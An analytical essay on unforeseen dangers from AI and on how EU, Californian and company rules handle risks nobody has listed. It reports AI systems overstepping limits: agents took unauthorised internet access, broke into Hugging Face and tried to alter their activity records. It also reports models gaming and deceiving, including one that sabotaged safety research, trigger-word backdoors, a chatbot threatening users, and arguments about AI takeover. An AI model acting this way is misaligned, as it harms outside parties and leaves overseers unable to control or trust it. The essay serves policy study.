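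An AI model can behave in ways nobody expected without causing a catastrophe. Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. A chatbot that says AI should enslave people has no means of enslaving anyone, and its developers can retrain it or switch it off. Researchers also found most of these surprises in laboratories, which is better than discovering them after a model is in wide use.

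The experiments show that developers cannot yet reliably predict the effects of their own training methods, so some faults will probably reach systems that people rely on. Tests will not catch every fault. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message, so a tester who never used the word would have seen nothing wrong.

The consequences of unexpected behaviour also grow as developers give AI systems more access. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident involving about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI had set them cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents communicated through an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into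 the AI company Hugging Face to get private information. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident was not a catastrophe, but it affected an outside company.

### A century of invention in ten years

AI may also increase the number of new technologies that people have to deal with each year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. Worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They calculate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. They expect research as a whole to accelerate sharply once AI does about as much of this work as people do.

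In one thought experiment about faster technological progress, everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 arrives by 1935. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts land on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

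If everything sped up equally, people would notice nothing unusual, but better machines do not make people think ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their list of the challenges this would bring includes new weapons and the seizure of power by small groups, and ends with "unknown unknowns". They think technologies nobody has imagined might make up most of what is coming, and that new ideas are even harder to predict than new machines. Someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century would have missed many of its main challenges. This resembles Ord's thought experiment about the scientists of 1930, except that the forecasters would have had a tenth of the time to correct their mistakes.

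As in Jones's "Russian roulette" model, faster invention alone does not change the total danger. It does increase the danger if people still discover hazards at the old speed. Chemists took about 44 years to work out that refrigerant gases could damage the ozone layer. If invention went ten times faster and that discovery still took 44 years, as many other new products would come into use in the meantime as in 440 years at the old pace, and any of them might have a hidden fault.

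AI could also shorten the delay in discovering dangers. Researchers discovered the danger of refrigerants largely by reasoning about where the gases went, and AI may do such work quickly. Other harms, such as slow-growing cancers, take years to appear regardless of how fast the reasoning is. The worst case is therefore a technology that AI can design quickly but whose harms take years to appear.

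### Whether research is already accelerating

The clearest signs of acceleration are in AI research. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, collected evidence on whether AI could start improving itself so fast that years of progress took months or less. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. These figures don't measure how much faster the company advances, since a laboratory that automates nearly all its coding may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

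Whether such automation leads to runaway progress depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that the effective size of its workforce, *A*, depends on the total research done so far, *R*:

*A* ∝ *R*ʳ

A larger workforce adds to total research, *R*, more quickly, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *R*ʳ⁻¹. If *r* is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If *r* is 1.5, it doubles each time *R* quadruples. If *r* is 0.5, it halves each time *R* quadruples, because good ideas run out faster than the workforce grows.

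Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster than it does today within about a year and a half of full automation.

The estimates of *r* rest on limited data, and computing power may be a more serious obstacle to runaway progress. If experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest models, the available data suggest that better software alone could not produce runaway progress, but nobody knows whether they do. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, which could slow progress. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for runaway progress but are probably approaching it.

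Even very rapid progress in AI might not speed up other technologies as much, because new materials need supply chains and drugs need trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect mathematics and computer science to advance faster than fields with slow or costly experiments. The first unforeseen dangers from faster research are therefore more likely to involve software, or AI itself, than a physical invention.

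Defences may keep up in some fields. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence in computer security could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. An unforeseen biological danger would be even harder to defend against, because nobody could start designing a vaccine until someone had recognised the disease.

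### An opponent whose methods nobody can name

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI much more intelligent than people would defeat them by means that nobody can name in advance. Chess shows why this could be reasonable. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict the program's moves. If the beginner could predict them, the program would not be much better at chess. On this view, if an AI is far more capable than people, they should expect to be unable to describe how it would win.

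A hostile AI would also be worse than most unforeseen dangers because it could respond to people's defences and look for whatever they had overlooked, which a harmful chemical cannot do. The symmetry argument would fail as well, since nobody would think that building a hostile AI was as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one.

But people who make the comparison with chess assume much of what they need to prove. They are confident that the program will win because it has won countless games under fixed rules, from an equal starting position. Ability cannot make up for every disadvantage, since a program that started with only its king could never checkmate anyone, however well it played. An AI in a data centre would start with some very strong advantages, such as speed and the ability to copy itself, but it would depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. The main question,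 which cannot be answered from chess, is how far intelligence could overcome that dependence.

Sienicki and Sienicki object that showing AI to be highly capable, or able to do severe harm, does not show that it could cause extinction. The harm must also spread, attempts to stop it must fail, and the survivors must be unable to adapt or recover, and each of these steps needs its own argument. They also argue that an AI would not necessarily seek power. More resources would help with many goals, but whether a system tries to get them depends on how its developers built it and what they allow it to do.

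If extinction requires five steps, each with an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that the later steps should have much higher probabilities, because an AI able to escape control and defeat every attempt to stop it could probably do the rest. If the first step still had an even chance but the other four each had a 90 per cent chance, the chance of extinction would be about 33 per cent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how capable the AI would be and whether it would try to harm people at all.

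The argument that AI could use methods people cannot name answers critics who demand a detailed plan of attack. But it is not evidence that a successful plan exists, since people would be equally unable to name the methods if there were none. Other claims criticised as untestable share this weakness. The incident at Hugging Face is slightly better evidence, because agents got past barriers in ways their developers had not intended. However, people could still recognise and describe afterwards what the agents had done, which was far short of defeating humanity.

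### Collapse from accumulated harms

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe even if no single system is especially powerful. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI suddenly kills everyone or ends humanity's prospects, with an *accumulative* one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken society over a long period, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

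Her example is set in 2035, when AI runs much of daily life. Fake videos have made people distrust the news. Governments watch their citizens closely, criminals break into household devices, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments or the media cannot agree on what has happened. Riots spread, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

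People have already foreseen each of the smaller harms in this story, but they might not foresee how the harms would interact. An agency that regulated fake videos and another that regulated trading software could each do its job well and still miss the danger from the two together. Manheim's fragile world has a similar weakness, because its hidden connections become visible only when something breaks.

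Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, so trouble can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global and makes an unforeseen one more plausible, but it gives much less reason to think that nobody could rebuild. COVID-19 is also an awkward example for her, because societies recovered from it.

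Another objection is that nobody can track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the model's complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex too, and she proposes computer simulations of how the harms might combine. These could reveal some dangerous interactions, but only among the harms and connections their designers had included. Her most useful proposal for unforeseen dangers is to avoid connecting every important system to the same AI. This would limit the damage from a fault, an attack or a hostile system, even if nobody knew which to expect.

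### AI as a means of finding dangers sooner

The abilities that could let AI produce new dangers could also help people find them. A chemical company could have AI work out where each new product ends up after use. A government could have it search for single factories that a whole industry depends on, like the one that made pigment for carmakers. People can already do both, but the work is slow and often nobody pays for it. Cheap AI labour would make it practical to check thousands of products that nobody has reason to suspect.

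Some evidence suggests that AI can help with safety research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own found better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts did. Chen and colleagues' method flagged some harmful examples in training data that OpenAI's own filter had missed. Removing suspect examples from a real dataset usually improved the resulting models' scores on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear. OpenAI suggested watching for its "misaligned persona" pattern during training as an early warning. That might catch a fault whose outward signs nobody had predicted, as long as the fault produced the same internal pattern.

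MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to become better than the best human forecasters and to help governments anticipate the effects of their policies. It could also help rival countries check that each is keeping an agreement. They think the overall effect on human reasoning will probably be good. But some dangers may arrive before the AI that could help with them, and new institutions take years to build, so they argue that governments should not leave all the preparation to future AI.

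Popper's argument that future discoveries cannot be predicted applies to AI as well as to people. But an AI could discover a danger in a simulation or a small laboratory test before a company sold the product around the world. Some dangers would then be foreseen without anyone having to predict them from present knowledge. The results would have to stay secure, because an AI that found an easy way to cause mass destruction would have discovered what Bostrom calls a black ball.

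People would also have to trust the AI that did the checking, and its faults might be unforeseen too. Evans described two cases to 80,000 Hours. When Anthropic's researchers gave real safety research work to the model that had learned to cheat, it tried to sabotage the research. Anthropic had also trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure what its AI could do without safeguards. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies, which the company had neither intended nor noticed at first.

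A developer who uses one AI to check another can test the checker by planting faults and counting how many it reports. That would expose a checker that overlooks faults, and perhaps one that conceals them. But even a checker that reported every planted fault might miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

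## What AI rules do about dangers nobody has listed

Most rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) start from a list of dangers. Some of their tools would also work against dangers missing from the list. A few proposals would restrict AI because nobody knows what the list leaves out.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change faster than researchers can study their effects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that are hard to remove. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

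Such evidence ages quickly. The report came out in February 2026 and covers work published before December 2025, so it could not include the incident at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. The first edition had needed an update within the year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was not enough to keep up with the field.

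Testing models before release only partly solves the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, that test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave once released, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

The choice between acting early and waiting for evidence is harder when a danger is unforeseen. When people suspect a particular danger, waiting usually brings evidence because somebody is studying it. Nobody studies a danger that nobody has thought of, so the evidence will come by accident or from the harm itself. Acting early is also harder, because a specific measure has to be aimed at a known danger. Governments can still choose measures that produce evidence or that they can easily reverse.

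### How much evidence a rule needs

Many people in the debate want "evidence-based AI policy", usually meaning that governments should not impose heavy restrictions without strong evidence of harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for risk management "rooted in science and fact" when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody has past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from highly capable AI. The venture capitalist Martin Casado thought regulators should keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of other computer systems.

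There is a good case for this position, because the drawbacks of a restriction are fairly certain, while a rule written for an imagined danger may not address the real one. Some supporters also ask for less than their opponents suggest. Seventeen researchers who called for evidence-based policy in 2024 wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" measures, and they favoured monitoring and incident reporting.

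Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding evidence before regulating AI can stop people from getting that evidence. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to share it. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in 2023, and Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. A run of successes can also mislead them, as with the shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

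Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a compulsory nutrition label is process. Not knowing whether an ingredient is dangerous can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label sooner. They list 15 process measures for AI, including registering models with the government, outside risk assessments and documented shutdown procedures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of these fully in place and the United States had one.

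This distinction matters for unforeseen dangers because a government needs to know much less to require reports than to ban something. But Casper and colleagues go too far in calling all 15 measures "fully risk-agnostic", since a company's internal risk assessment covers only the risks its staff think of. Like the asbestos case, the paper's historical examples, such as tobacco and fossil fuels, concern dangers that people had already identified.

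They also consider the objection that their measures would burden developers, and reply that leading companies had already promised to take some of the most demanding steps. That is a fair reply for the large companies. They do not discuss another drawback, which is that the reports may be filled in by people who would otherwise be looking for faults.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers for "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". The two sides still disagree, mainly about whether a government should restrict anything before there is evidence.

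### Rules that begin with a list

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. Before putting a powerful model on the market, a company that has signed the code begins by "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model". It then analyses each identified risk and normally defines tiers of capability for it, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company may go ahead only if it judges each identified risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable.

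A danger missing from the list has no tier, so no test result can show that a model has reached one. But the list can grow, because the company builds it from broad types of harm and must consider earlier incidents and near misses.

The code applies the precautionary principle, particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". In practice, this means only that companies should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. Extrapolation may help with a danger that grows along a known trend, but it would not have helped anyone foresee emergent misalignment.

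The code's rule on testing comes closest to addressing unforeseen dangers. Companies must include open-ended tests "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But these tests are part of analysing risks the company has already identified. A tester exploring what a model knows about viruses might find an unrelated danger by chance, but the rule does not require a separate search for such dangers.

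The code also requires a company to allow for mistakes in its own reasoning. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin that accounts for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", though it can choose the size of the margin. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed safety arguments supports the same precaution.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has a narrower scope. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as "a foreseeable and material risk" of severe harm from a frontier model. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with making a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

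Lawyers usually take "foreseeable" to mean what a reasonable person could have foreseen, whether or not anyone did. A rule about foreseeable dangers could therefore cover a danger that nobody had listed if a careful developer would have found it, but it would not cover one that no developer could have found.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) says the law mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. A California Assembly committee called this "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. SB-53 is much narrower than SB 1047, which a legislative analysis described as covering harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

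New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the New York law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for these reports. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

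### Tools that can work without a named danger

A tool's value against an unlisted danger depends largely on what sets it off.

| Tool | Where it appears | What sets it off | Does somebody have to name the danger first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tiers and targeted tests | EU code, company frameworks | A model nears a level defined for an identified risk | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk assessments | California | A foreseeable risk | Yes |
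| Incident reports | EU code, California, New York | Harm, or in some cases a near miss | Not in the EU code, partly in California |
| Whistleblower protection | EU code, California | An employee's concern | Partly |
| Outside testing and audits | EU code, Illinois | A new model, or the calendar | Not always |
| Staged release | EU code | The decision to release a model | No |
| Withdrawing a model | EU code | A risk that the company finds unacceptable | No, but somebody has to notice it |

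Under the EU code, the deadline for an incident report depends on what happened rather than why. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a company has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must later add an analysis of the root cause and any relevant data on near misses. Such a report could reveal an entirely new danger.

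California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes injury, theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. A new kind of harm might not fit any of these categories.

Both systems depend on someone connecting the harm to the model, which is unlikely when the harm is as slow as the damage to the ozone layer. To preserve evidence, the EU code has companies track relevant information before anything goes wrong, because it may otherwise "be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". They must keep incident records for at least five years and technical documentation for ten. Both periods are much shorter than chemists took to discover the ozone damage.

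Employees may notice a danger before it causes harm. California protects people who report dangers "resulting from a catastrophic risk" or violations of the law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Because a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable, an employee worried about an unfamiliar danger cannot be certain of protection, though a danger becomes easier to call foreseeable once somebody has described it. Under the EU code, one sign of a healthy company culture is that the company does not retaliate against anyone with reasonable grounds for a report about systemic risk. This covers risks the company has not listed, but it is an example of good practice, not a firm rule. The code's chairs and vice-chairs thought existing legal protection inadequate and wanted the EU's AI Office to open a dedicated channel for such reports.

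Outsiders may find dangers that a company's own staff missed. The code gives independent evaluators free access to a model after release, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe. The company may not retaliate against them for what they publish, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

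Suppose each evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of noticing an unexpected fault. Ten evaluators working independently would have a 65 per cent chance of finding it between them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten ran the same tests, they would do hardly better than one. Auditors in Illinois could face a similar limit if they only check whether a company has followed its own framework, because they would miss any danger it leaves out.

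Staged release applies Read's advice to introduce products slowly and on a small scale. If a fault appears in one in 100,000 conversations, a trial with 10,000 users having ten conversations each would produce about one case. An immediate release to 100 million users would produce about 10,000 at the same rate of use. Somebody still has to recognise the single case in the trial as a warning. The code lists staged access as an example of a safety measure but does not require it in every case.

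A company that finds a risk unacceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". These measures could work against any danger people notice in time, if the company can still reach every copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The possibility of unforeseen dangers is therefore a strong reason to delay publishing a model's weights, even when the model has passed every test.

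These tools also work less well inside the companies, where the newest systems are first used. Chan and colleagues found that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify what the company should report. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters, but this too works only if somebody has identified the risk. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing independent inspectors inside some companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants. Inspectors who watch the work every day could notice things that companies are not required to report.

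Regulators also need people whose job is to look for new dangers, because otherwise a report of an unfamiliar danger could reach the right office and go unread. The code's chairs and vice-chairs warned that AI Office staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and think about what they meant. They recommended a foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 people.

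### What companies have promised

Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Like the EU code, most of them list dangerous capabilities and safeguards for each.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, committed the company to a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", meaning new categories of catastrophic risk. The April 2025 revision emphasised criteria for choosing which risks to track. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The revision also has separate research categories for risks that do not yet meet these criteria.

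OpenAI's criteria are sensible for deciding which known risks to focus on, but they require a risk to be measurable, and nobody can measure a danger they have not foreseen. The research categories help only after somebody has suggested a danger. OpenAI can still add to either group, but a general process for reviewing proposed additions is weaker than a standing commitment to look for new dangers.

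Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pausing if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that November the organisers of a critical public statement cited the decision against it, The Next Web reported. Those commitments depended on specified capability thresholds, so an unlisted danger would probably not have triggered them. Dropping them still matters for such dangers, because a company that has prepared to stop for one reason can more easily stop for another. But a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals.

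In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a release for safety. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen dangers, because OpenAI already knew how to test for deception and exceeding instructions. Poor results on such broad tests may still warn of other faults, since different kinds of misbehaviour can appear together, as they did in emergent misalignment. But shelving a release does not prevent harm from any use of the model inside the company.

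### Restrictions that rest on ignorance

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The ban would apply even if nobody could say how superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. An effective ban would therefore prevent unforeseen catastrophes from superintelligence for as long as it lasted.

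The statement is the most protective of the current proposals, but its ban would do nothing about a danger from weaker AI, such as the gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh described. It is also unclear when the ban would end. Scientists might wrongly agree that superintelligence was safe, or they might never agree, because no research can show that every danger has been found. If superintelligence in fact carried no such danger, people would lose whatever medicines, wealth and protection it could have brought, perhaps for generations. Those losses, and the cost of policing the ban in every country able to train a large model, could make it the most expensive of the proposals.

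OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more gradual restriction on 30 November 2026. As The Next Web reported, they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* words that actually occur in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

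perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a rule could forbid companies from going below a certain perplexity.

A limit like this restrains general ability rather than one dangerous skill, so it could delay a danger that nobody had listed and give researchers time to study each level. But the decision to go beyond a limit depends on "adequate safeguards", and a company can show that its safeguards are adequate only against dangers that somebody has described. Limits on a single model also do not control how many copies run together or what those copies can access, and both mattered in the Hugging Face incident.

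Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks and can become much more capable without getting better at predicting text. This objection is especially serious for unforeseen dangers, because the measure could encourage the kind of training in which Anthropic's model learned to cheat.

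If there were no hidden danger, the limits would do less harm than a ban, since companies could keep using and improving models below each limit. The limits would still delay some benefits, and an agreement among today's leaders might make it harder for newcomers to catch up. Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki, separately suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favoured.

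*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is. Druzin and colleagues base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and on states' duty to protect the right to life under human rights treaties. They criticise existing rules for dealing piecemeal with matters such as privacy and consumer safety.

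Both steps of the argument are open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets one of the main treaties, describes the duty to protect life in terms of threats that states can reasonably foresee. Extinction from loss of control over AI arguably meets that test, because many experts have warned of it. A danger that nobody has thought of does not, so the argument, like California's law, covers only foreseeable dangers.

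The duty could still help indirectly. A state regulating AI because of dangers experts had described might require outside inspection or slower releases, which would also reduce some dangers nobody had described. If AI turned out to be harmless, the loss from regulating it would depend on the measures chosen, because the principle does not specify how strict they must be. A state could claim to comply by requiring incident reports, or cite the same duty to justify a ban.
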